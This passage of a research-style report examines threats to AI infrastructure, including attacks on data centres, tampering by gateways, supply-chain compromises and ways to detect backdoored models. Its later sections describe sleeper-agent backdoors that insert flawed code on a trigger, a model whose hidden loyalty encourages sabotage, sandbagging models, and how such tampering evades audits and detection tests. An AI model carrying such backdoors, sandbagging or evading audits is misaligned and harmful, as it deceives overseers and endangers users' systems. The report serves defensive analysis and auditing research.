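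Anyone running a model or a gateway at these sites would have lost it too, and might have struggled to replace it. Haranas quotes the head of an American cloud company as saying that few people realise how scarce inference capacity is. A customer can move a website to almost any spare server, but a large model needs specialised chips that other customers may already be using.

Attribution is unusually simple, since Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. The military effect is much less clear. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that American forces run Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but nobody has disclosed whether the strikes interrupted it. An Air Force contractor told reporters that more sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United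 States, although some contractors' data may have been affected. The strikes show that a state at war will bomb commercial data centres, but they are weak evidence about deterrence by sabotage because they were not an attempt to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

### Two outages without an attacker

Ordinary software faults caused the two largest cloud outages of late 2025. The AWS outage of 19–20 October began with DynamoDB, a database in Northern Virginia that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly draws up a list of the database's internet addresses and three copies of a second program publish it. One copy, running late, replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses, so other programs could not find the database.

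Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted about 14.5 hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost its connections to many of them, and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to all of them at once. AWS had no established procedure for this. For about an hour and a half, users of one AWS data-analysis service also could not run queries with ordinary accounts in any region, because the service checked those accounts in Virginia. A ministry that pays for a backup in another region may have a similar dependence without knowing it.

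Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, had its outage on 18 November. A routine database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file used by a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. This pushed the file over a fixed limit, and the software reading it crashed across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare (2025) says most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and everything worked after nearly six. On 5 December the network failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

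In November, Cloudflare's staff first thought they were under attack. Good and bad versions of the file alternated every five minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on someone else's servers, went down at the same time. Engineers were confident of the cause only about two hours after the first automatic alert. They needed that long even with full access to their own machines, so customers can hardly rule out an attack from outside. Staff could also mistake an attack for an accident, for example if a hostile insider sent out an oversized file.

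Some Cloudflare customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away large numbers of real people. In this small, accidental example of an integrity failure, corrupted data led to wrong automated decisions, and those customers saw no error message.

### The attack on DeepSeek

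In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, attackers hit the company's services with distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many computers at once. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* reports that XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January and saw them escalate on 27 and 28 January. XLab also saw many attempts to guess passwords. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports that NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, recorded separate waves on 25, 26 and 27 January.

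According to NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek moved its website to a new internet address, but the attackers soon followed and also hit the chat service and the interface that other companies' programs use. The company restricted new registrations while letting existing users log in. The disruption lasted several days. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart that week, so some of the strain probably came from new users, and the published figures do not separate their traffic from the attack.

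Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. DeepSeek did not reply when reporters asked about the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times drew attention to American internet addresses among the thousands involved. That is poor evidence, because attackers usually send such floods through hijacked computers, which can be in any country. XLab concluded that the attackers had hired professional networks of such computers, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*. A government could have paid for them, but so could a competitor, a criminal or an angry investor.

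| Event | Cause | Length of disruption | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Flood of traffic | Several days, on and off | Unknown |
| AWS, October 2025 | Software fault | About 14.5 hours | No attacker |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Software fault | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six in all | No attacker |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | More than six months, with some data lost for good | Iran, which claimed the strikes |

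In the two outages without an attacker, engineers could correct the fault and restart undamaged machines. DeepSeek's attackers adapted to its defences, and Iran destroyed equipment that AWS then had to replace in a war zone. The software faults nevertheless show that an intruder in the right system could, at least for a day, cause a similar outage without firing a missile.

### What the outages cost

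The lengths of these outages were measured, but most of the published costs were estimated with models. Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that American companies lost $500–650 million in the October AWS outage, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). It drew on its own monitoring, which showed a severe phase of about two and a half hours and a patchier one of seven and a half.

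CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated only insured losses, but for the whole world. Its preliminary range was $38–581 million, according to Claims Journal (2025). The firm ran the event through a model of insurers' portfolios, and thought it had probably affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. CyberCube called the event "well within insurers' expectations". Neither company counted paid claims or separated AI services from everything else that failed.

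The best-known figure for the Gulf strikes is the about $150 million in credits that Amazon gave its customers. Both DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) and Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* take it from Forbes, so they do not confirm each other. The figure excludes damage to buildings and equipment, and any losses by banks and other customers. Amazon's insurers will not pay for the damage, because such policies normally exclude war. A company that models its losses on ordinary outages could find that an outage caused by a state attack lasts longer and is uninsured.

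### How far governments depend on a few models

The damage from losing or corrupting a model depends on how much work relies on it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. In their summary, they write that "over 60%" use it daily, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. The survey also measures how often employees use AI, not how much they depend on it, and an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write them without it.

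From August 2022 to August 2023, the number of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. These figures are old, and potential value is what the contracts could be worth, not what the department has spent.

Dependence on a few suppliers is easier to see in the cloud services that AI models run on. The US military's main contract for commercial cloud computing is worth up to $9 billion and covers only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI. Kahn adds that, according to several news organisations, American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the attacks on Iran. This shows that at least one commercial model has had a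 part in wartime decisions, but not how many decisions relied on it or whether officers had another way to do the same work. Without that information, any estimate of what a government would lose if one model failed or turned hostile is largely guesswork.

### Disclosure and wrong decisions

Disclosure has already had victims, including the organisations whose credentials attackers stole through LiteLLM. An organisation can cancel a stolen password but cannot take back information that a rival has read. Suppose a trade ministry uses a model to work out the cost of possible concessions in a negotiation. A foreign intelligence service that read those prompts for a month would know which concessions the ministry was considering and how much it could afford to give up. The ministry might accept a worse deal and never learn why. No insurer's estimate would include this kind of damage.

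The damage from wrong decisions is even harder to estimate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine intelligence analysts relying on a model that consistently underestimates an adversary, and policymakers reading briefings that favour the adversary's interests. No comparable case involving an AI model has become public. Even for fast16, which produced false calculations, outsiders don't know how much time or money the victims wasted.

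The damage would depend heavily on how a model's answers are checked. If a model wrongly clears a supplier in a sanctions check, the bank handling the payment will probably run a separate check and may stop the payment. A slight bias spread over thousands of intelligence summaries would get no separate check if the analysts who review them use the same model.

### A coding agent that sabotages American software

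Banerjee and Aarne's most detailed scenario is set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at a leading AI company, study how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The company's next coding agent learns to add exploitable flaws when code shows signs of being American, such as the naming styles of federal contractors. It adds them rarely enough that they look like ordinary programming mistakes. Banks, government agencies and defence contractors install the flawed code, and China uses it to break into financial, military and industrial systems. The AI company discovers the backdoor after nine months, and the United States has to rewrite years of software because nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code.

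The scenario depends on several assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes about 95% of new code at top US technology companies | Large companies reported 25–30% when Banerjee and Aarne wrote, and AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies | Competing models share the work, so one backdoor would reach only part of it |
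| Poisoned public code gets into the training data and has the intended effect | 250 documents were enough to backdoor test models, and these attackers have studied the filters | The test documents faced no filter and taught the models only to produce gibberish |
| The agent can recognise American code | Anthropic trained models to write flawed code only when the prompt gave a certain year | Programmers everywhere share packages and conventions, many of them American |
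| Reviewers take the flaws for honest mistakes | Human and AI programmers often make such mistakes | Reviewers and automated tools try to remove flaws whatever their origin |
| The attackers can find the flaws and use them | They know which mistakes the agent tends to make | Much of the code is private, so they would have to search for flaws from outside |
| The backdoor stays hidden for nine months | The SolarWinds intruders were inside some customers' networks for about that long | Developers often replace their models sooner, and the next model may not have the backdoor |
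| Victims have to rewrite everything | Intruders may have used the flaws to install other backdoors | Only code written or changed in those nine months is directly suspect |

The trigger is the scenario's weakest point. The AI company is American, and its engineers presumably use the agent on their own software every day, so a trigger that responds to American code in general would put flaws in front of the people best able to trace them. Banerjee and Aarne's narrower triggers, such as a secret word planted by a spy, would be much harder to find, but the agent would then sabotage only the chosen organisations. The nationwide disaster needs a broad trigger, which would be harder to keep secret for nine months. A hidden attack on one contractor or ministry is therefore more plausible than one on the whole economy.

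A complete rewrite also seems unlikely. After finding the trigger, the developer could run the poisoned agent with and without it, learn what kinds of flaw the agent adds, and search for those first, though it could not guarantee finding every flaw.

### How much code would need checking

Banerjee and Aarne put no price on the recovery. A rough calculation shows what it would depend on. For one organisation,

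suspect lines = new lines per month × share written by the agent × months undetected

If a bank adds 500,000 lines of code a month and the poisoned agent writes 40% of them, 1.8 million lines are suspect after nine months. If a specialist can check 200 lines an hour and costs $150 an hour, the review takes 9,000 hours, or about five people working for a year, and costs $1.35 million. If the agent added one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines and reviewers find 70% of them, 54 of the 180 flaws remain after the review.

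All of these numbers are invented for illustration, except the nine months and the 95% share, which come from the scenario.

| | Agent writes 40%, caught after one month | Agent writes 40%, caught after nine months | Agent writes 95%, caught after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect lines | 200,000 | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Hours of review | 1,000 | 9,000 | 21,400 |
| Cost of review | $150,000 | $1.35 million | $3.2 million |
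| Flaws left after review | 6 | 54 | 128 |

A large bank could afford any of these reviews, but finding the reviewers would be harder. If 10,000 organisations of this size faced the middle case at once, they would need about 50,000 specialists for a year, at a total cost of $13.5 billion. AI tools could do much of the checking faster and more cheaply, provided the model behind them was not trained on the same poisoned code.

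The 54 remaining flaws would cause more lasting trouble than the bill. The bank would not know how many there were or where they were. A second review that also found 70% would leave about 16, but it would probably find a smaller share because the first reviewers would have caught the easy ones. The bank would eventually have to decide whether to replace software that might be sound or keep running it and risk an intrusion.

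Code at least stays in the files, where people can inspect it again. A ministry that had relied on a corrupted model for advice would have to find out which decisions the advice had influenced. If it had kept no record of the prompts and answers, it could not reconstruct them by asking the repaired model. Some of the decisions, such as a signed contract or a rejected asylum claim, might already be hard to reverse.

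## Detecting altered traffic and software

To detect tampering, an organisation needs a trustworthy reference to compare with what it received. Software publishers can supply one for a file. A model's answer usually has no such reference, because a customer who connects through a gateway sees only what the gateway delivers.

### Files and the systems that build them

A matching checksum shows that a file is identical to the one the checksum was computed from. The expected checksum has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control, because an intruder on a download site can replace both the file and the checksum posted next to it.

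Package managers, the programs that download and install dependencies, can record each package's checksum in a lockfile and reject any later copy that differs. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect a compromised registry adding malicious code to legitimate packages. By default, more than half had no lockfile check that would catch the tampering. Only two managers checked everything they downloaded. A lockfile also doesn't protect users if the package was already malicious when they first installed it.

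A valid signature proves that someone with access to the publisher's private key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the signer was the publisher, which is why OpenAI replaced its Mac certificate, or that the file was safe when it was signed. A signature check would have stopped the Notepad++ attackers' update, but not the malicious versions of Orion and LiteLLM, which the suppliers' own systems signed. Signatures are also useless if nobody checks them, and Ryan found that signing was common but verification was not.

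A developer can sign a list of checksums for every file in a model's release, so that verification fails if anyone later changes the weights, tokenizer, loading scripts or chat template. A model that was poisoned before signing would still pass.

A build record is a signed statement from a build system that names the source code and process used to make a file. With npm's trusted publishing, the registry accepts a release directly from an approved build system, so programmers need not store a password that someone could steal. A customer who required build records would have rejected the LiteLLM versions that attackers uploaded directly in March and the Mastra package that they published by hand.

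On 1 June 2026, other attackers hijacked the build system itself at Red Hat, a maker of Linux software, and released 32 malicious packages with valid build records (Tech Times, *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow*, 2026). In July, GitHub described recent changes to npm and its own build service meant to disrupt such attacks (Ose and Steindler, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, 2026). The changes did not stop all of them. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one programming tool in August, all with valid records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September. In October, it emerged that a flaw in trusted publishing itself had exposed more than 1,500 packages (Adebayo, *npm Trusted Publishing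 flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, 2026).

A reproducible build can expose a hijacked build system, because a clean system will produce a different file from the same source. SolarWinds could have caught its intruders this way. The method fails if the malicious code is in the source itself.

A transparency log can show a customer whether other customers received the same file, which the checks above cannot. Publishers can add entries to this public list, but nobody can remove them without being detected. If an updater installs only files on the list, an attacker who prepares a special version for one ministry has to list that version publicly. Someone still has to read the log and investigate unexplained entries.

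| Check | What a pass shows | An attack it would catch | An attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches the expected value | A file altered on a download site, if the value came from elsewhere | Replacement of both the file and the value |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this file | The Notepad++ update | SolarWinds; LiteLLM in October |
| Build record | An approved build system made the file | LiteLLM in March | Red Hat's hijacked build system |
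| Reproducible build | The file matches its source code | SolarWinds | Malicious code in the source |
| Transparency log | The file is on a public list | A secret version for one customer | A malicious release sent to everyone |

### Screening tool calls on the user's machine

Liu and colleagues, who found nine gateways injecting malicious code, also tested three defences that customers can install without the provider's help. Crosley reports the results. The team used its own programs to generate artificial commands for the test, so the rates might differ for real attacks and real work.

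The first defence, a strict policy gate, blocks any command that downloads from a website or installs a package outside an approved list. It blocked all 500 commands that the researchers had altered to run an attacker's code, and all 500 that installed a malicious package in place of a real one. It also wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. Every command it wrongly blocked was a download from a copy of a legitimate site that was missing from the list.

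An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. They could put their program on an approved website, or first place a script on the user's machine and have an innocent-looking command run it later. Crosley also notes that the study describes the gate in two ways, once with a list of packages and once with only a list of websites. A gate that checks only the website would miss a malicious package with a slightly misspelled name, because the package comes from an approved registry.

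Anomaly screening gives each tool call a score based on features such as risky command patterns.

| False alarms allowed | Altered commands caught | Substituted packages caught | Attacks that wait for a trigger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 1% | 43.5% | Almost none | Not reported |

These false-alarm rates would be a serious burden. If a ministry's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and a gateway alters one, screening at the higher setting produces about 670 false alarms and has an even chance of missing a substituted package. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts. At the lower setting, they would get about 100 false alarms a day and probably miss the attack.

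The last defence was a tamper-evident log that records each request and answer, the gateway's address and a checksum of the raw answer. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes, or 1.26 gigabytes for a million calls. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but if a gateway turns out to be hostile, the customer can use it to identify the sessions and passwords that passed through that gateway. Because the log records answers only as they arrived, the customer would need the provider's originals to learn whether the gateway altered them.

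Higher bills can be another sign of tampering. The gateway that Luo and colleagues built prompts the model to write a new explanation for each altered answer, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that step. A customer who tracks usage step by step might notice the increase, but an attacker can avoid it by skipping the new explanation.

### Answers signed by the provider

Luo and colleagues designed a provider-side signature that stopped every altered tool call in their tests. Their scheme converts the part of an answer that the agent will carry out into a standard form and signs only that part. Gateways often rearrange fields or spacing for harmless reasons, which would invalidate a signature on the raw answer. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. It requires a signature on every answer over that connection, so a gateway cannot avoid the check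 by deleting the signature.

The tests included changes to 353 short programs and 58 changes to Django. In a separate test of everyday office tasks, the program accepted all 694 unaltered answers. Signing, checking and encrypting took about 3 milliseconds, while the model took nearly 18 seconds to produce a typical answer.

The scheme does not cover ordinary prose, so a gateway could still delete a "not" from a written answer. The tests also left out gateways that translate answers between providers' formats, though such translation is one of the main reasons for using a gateway. The signature shows only that the provider's system sent the tool call. An intruder who had corrupted the inference server would get a valid signature, just as the SolarWinds attackers did.

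The researchers signed the answers on their own equipment, and providers would have to adopt the scheme before customers could use it. Liu and colleagues propose a similar signature that would also cover the model's name and a random number chosen by the customer, so that a gateway could not replay an old answer. Neither proposal protects a password in a request that the gateway can read.

### Gateways inside attested hardware

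Xie and colleagues designed a gateway, AEGIS, to prevent its operator from reading or changing traffic. It requires nothing from the provider. Its forwarding program runs in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider are handled outside the enclave.

Before sending a request, the user's machine gets an attestation from the enclave. The hardware computes a checksum of the program loaded in the enclave and signs it. The user's machine compares this checksum with the expected one and does not send the request if they differ. Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program does what it should, so somebody also has to read the code. The forwarding program is only 851 lines long and has a reproducible build. Its checksum is published in a transparency log, so that the operator cannot show one customer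 a different version.

The researchers planted ten faults in the program to test how easy it was to inspect. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. A skilled attacker might hide something subtler than the faults the researchers devised.

Four kinds of attack worked against an ordinary gateway: rewriting commands, substituting packages, attacking only after a trigger, and stealing passwords. AEGIS blocked all four. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2 from the enclave and the rest from ordinary forwarding. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. These delays are small compared with the second or so that a model takes to give even a short answer.

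The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and could use them to infer parts of a streamed answer. AEGIS removes any padding the provider added when it repackages each answer. The enclave would also accept a false certificate for the provider if a trusted issuer had been tricked or, like DigiNotar, broken into.

### Breaking the hardware's proof

Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that break this assumption for widely used server chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a small device inserted between a memory module and its slot. The chips encrypt the enclave's memory, but identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. In TEE.fail, the attacker monitors the encrypted traffic and uses these repetitions to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes several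 addresses point to one physical location and exploits the overlap.

Researchers used TEE.fail, a device that costs less than $1,000, to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a key can sign a false attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their chips are meant to resist, and neither planned a fix. The stolen keys also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

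The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of its operating system. A stranger would struggle to get either in a guarded data centre. But someone who operates a gateway on their own machine has both, and attestation is supposed to keep that very operator honest. Customers therefore need to know who holds the machine as well as what it is running.

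AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a different system from those the two attacks broke. Customers therefore have to trust Amazon, which owns and vouches for the hardware, instead of the gateway's operator. A government with legal power over Amazon might still be able to interfere.

Some attacks on attestation need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan server chips derive their attestation keys. Attestation makes tampering harder for most gateway operators, but a state that has one of these chips in its own building can probably forge attestations.

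### Comparing answers with the official service

A customer can test for a swapped model by asking a gateway questions that the official model usually answers correctly and cheaper models usually get wrong. Suppose the official model scores 95% on these questions and the substitute 40%. If the gateway swaps a share *s* of the answers, the expected score is

0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.40 × *s*

At 20% swapped, this gives 84%. The number of questions needed to detect the drop is roughly

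[(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the official score and p₁ the expected score after swapping. The figure 1.645 limits the risk of accusing an honest gateway to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. The formula assumes that the customer already knows the official score. A customer who has to measure it must put more questions to both services.

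| Share of answers swapped | Expected score | Questions if the official score is known | Questions for each service if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 37 | 95 |
| 10% | 89.5% | 126 | 291 |
| 2% | 93.9% | About 2,600 | About 5,400 |

The formula is an approximation and is a little optimistic for small tests. With 37 questions, the customer would flag a gateway that got five or more wrong. Under this rule, the customer would flag an honest gateway 3.6% of the time and catch the 20% swap 73% of the time.

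The test cannot catch an attacker who alters only the answers about one supplier if the customer asks only about other things, however many questions they ask. The customer must also reach the official service directly, because if both sets of questions go through the same gateway, the comparison can fail as it did for fast16's victims, whose second computer gave the same wrong result as the first.

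Wu and colleagues simulated several kinds of swap to see how often their own test would detect them.

| Official model | Substitute | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 54% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% |

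The test worked poorly when the substitute was good at the same questions. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, needs a copy of the model's weights but no official service. The tester runs the model locally and measures how unlikely each of the gateway's answers is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, which make a whole batch of answers slightly more or less likely, so the program first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the individual answers that still look unusual.

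With 200 requests and 10% of answers swapped, the program detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, for less than $0.16 in fees. At 26 services believed to be honest, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. But in one test, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the program missed the swap every time when 10% of answers were swapped and 93% of the time when 25% were. Customers cannot use this method for Claude or GPT-6, because their developers keep the weights private.

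A test called IRIS prompts a model for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) report in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that, for pairs of models IRIS could tell apart well enough, it caught a 30% swap 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. IRIS also flagged a difference in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers offering the same model. The researchers attribute these results to real technical differences, such as storing the weights with less precision to save memory. A flag may therefore mean only that a provider has set up its machines differently.

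A dishonest provider can evade any of these tests by recognising the test questions and sending them to the real model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. A request for random digits would be easy to spot, so questions that resemble the customer's normal work are safer.

An answer from the right model can still be altered. Luo and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare the wording of altered and genuine answers. The test flagged 90% of runs in which the gateway had changed the question, but only 54% of those in which the gateway had changed the answer and had the same model rewrite the explanation. The researchers call the altered answers statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. The 54% detection rate contradicts this, although a customer who relied on the test would still miss nearly half of these attacks.

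### Who is told

Official guidance recommends many of the file checks. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to record where AI data comes from, verify the data with checksums and sign approved changes. The advice is voluntary and covers stored data much more than answers passing through a gateway.

Legal duties to report an attack depend mostly on who suffered it and what harm followed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It defines a serious incident mainly by outcomes such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

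California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if the changes lead to death or injury. If a spy altered a model so that it gave one ministry slightly worse advice, the change would probably not meet that condition.

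European rules for software makers fit supply-chain attacks better. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident, including one that could put malicious code into the product. They must also tell affected users. The duty falls mainly on commercial suppliers, so a volunteer who maintains a free package may be exempt. Anonymous operators of cheap gateways are unlikely to report anything.

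AI companies also share some information voluntarily. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Government testers also work directly with some of these companies. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day of the report. Customers usually hear about such flaws only after they are fixed, if at all.

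Researchers who find a problem also have to decide whom to tell. Luo and colleagues informed the maintainers of New API and the makers of affected agents, including Anthropic, and set a 90-day disclosure window. Wu and colleagues kept the names of all 20 gateways private because they could not show that any operator had acted maliciously. This is fair to the operators, but customers cannot tell from the study whether they use the gateway that gave the worst answers.

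## Detecting an altered model

If somebody corrupted a model before its developer signed it, every checksum will still match, so auditors have to examine the model itself. They can test its responses to prompts, study its weights, or record its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

### Crude damage and narrow tampering

Banerjee and Aarne argue that routine checks should catch crude tampering. A loss of ability shows up on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models. Random changes to the weights cause a jump in prediction errors, and uniform political bias shows up under repeated questioning. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US State Department already have tests for such bias.

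These checks work when the damage affects many answers, so an attacker who changes only a few can evade them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a small model trained to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoned training, it almost always agrees with the user's mistake when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", but it still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it did before.

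Prediction errors can stay almost unchanged too. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open Chinese model Qwen 2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician. The models did this only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. During training, the researchers penalised any departure from the original model's predictions in ordinary conversations. The remaining difference, measured as KL divergence, was below 0.006. On text like the original model's own, that multiplies perplexity by less than

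e^0.006 ≈ 1.006

which is a rise of 0.6%. Harmless fine-tuning could easily cause a change of that size. And if the poisoned data was present from the start of training, the developer has no clean copy to compare with.

The claim about political bias holds best for biases that testers already suspect. A government that expects a model to favour the Chinese Communist Party, for example, can ask it about the party directly. Biases that testers don't suspect can be harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent look for them. One version expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with this version, and did not know what to look for, found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts.

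### Why random tests miss rare triggers

Suppose a backdoor fires on one request in 100,000. The chance that *n* random requests will set it off at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

With 10,000 tests, the chance is about 10%.

| How often the backdoor fires | Chance of setting it off in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
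| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million |

A trigger with two independent conditions, each present in one in 1,000 requests, belongs in the bottom row. A service that handles ten million requests a day would still set it off about ten times a day.

The numbers of tests in the table are too low unless testers recognise every bad answer. If they notice only one in five of the flaws that a backdoor adds to code, they need five times as many tests.

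More tests do not help if every test lacks the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out passwords and keys through an extra tool call, but only when the system date is in 2026. Tests throughout 2025 would have found nothing, and from 1 January 2026 the agent would have leaked data on nearly every request that used a tool. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and standard safety benchmarks missed it. Testers could have exposed it in minutes by changing the date, so deliberately varying dates, customers, languages and file types works better than drawing more random questions.

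### Games between saboteurs and auditors

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four auditing teams discovered it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The teams had no clean models to examine, so the game could not measure how often they would have wrongly flagged one.

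A later game by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners also included models with no hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which performed below their ability in tests. One, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that imitated the mistakes of an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt began with a secret string. The other, Oak, underperformed only in hacking exercises, and showed its full ability when the list of tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

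The three honest models were meant to look suspicious. One sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and another overused double negatives. The third was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with poor scores.

The auditors, a team of three or four, had the weights of all five models and a weaker model they knew to be honest. They spent up to 160 working hours reading answers, trying different prompts and checking activations for signs of deception. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was hiding something, and they named Cedar as the only model fit for use.

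The auditors then had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked example raised its scores sharply, which exposed its sabotage. The auditors also cleared one honest model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak and finished with two right out of five, slightly worse than chance. They had run out of time to try the same method on Oak's hacking exercises, where later analysis suggests it would have worked. Five models and one team of auditors are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the game shows how easily a model's odd habits can mislead people looking for sabotage.

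AuditBench repeated the search many more times with an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to disclose them. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses. It succeeded in 36% of attempts by chatting alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text.

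Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none matched the best questioning tools. One tool, which adjusted activations to make a model more honest, cut the success rate to 22% because models began producing false confessions of faults. Results also depended heavily on how the suspect model was trained. Success averaged 51% across all tools on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

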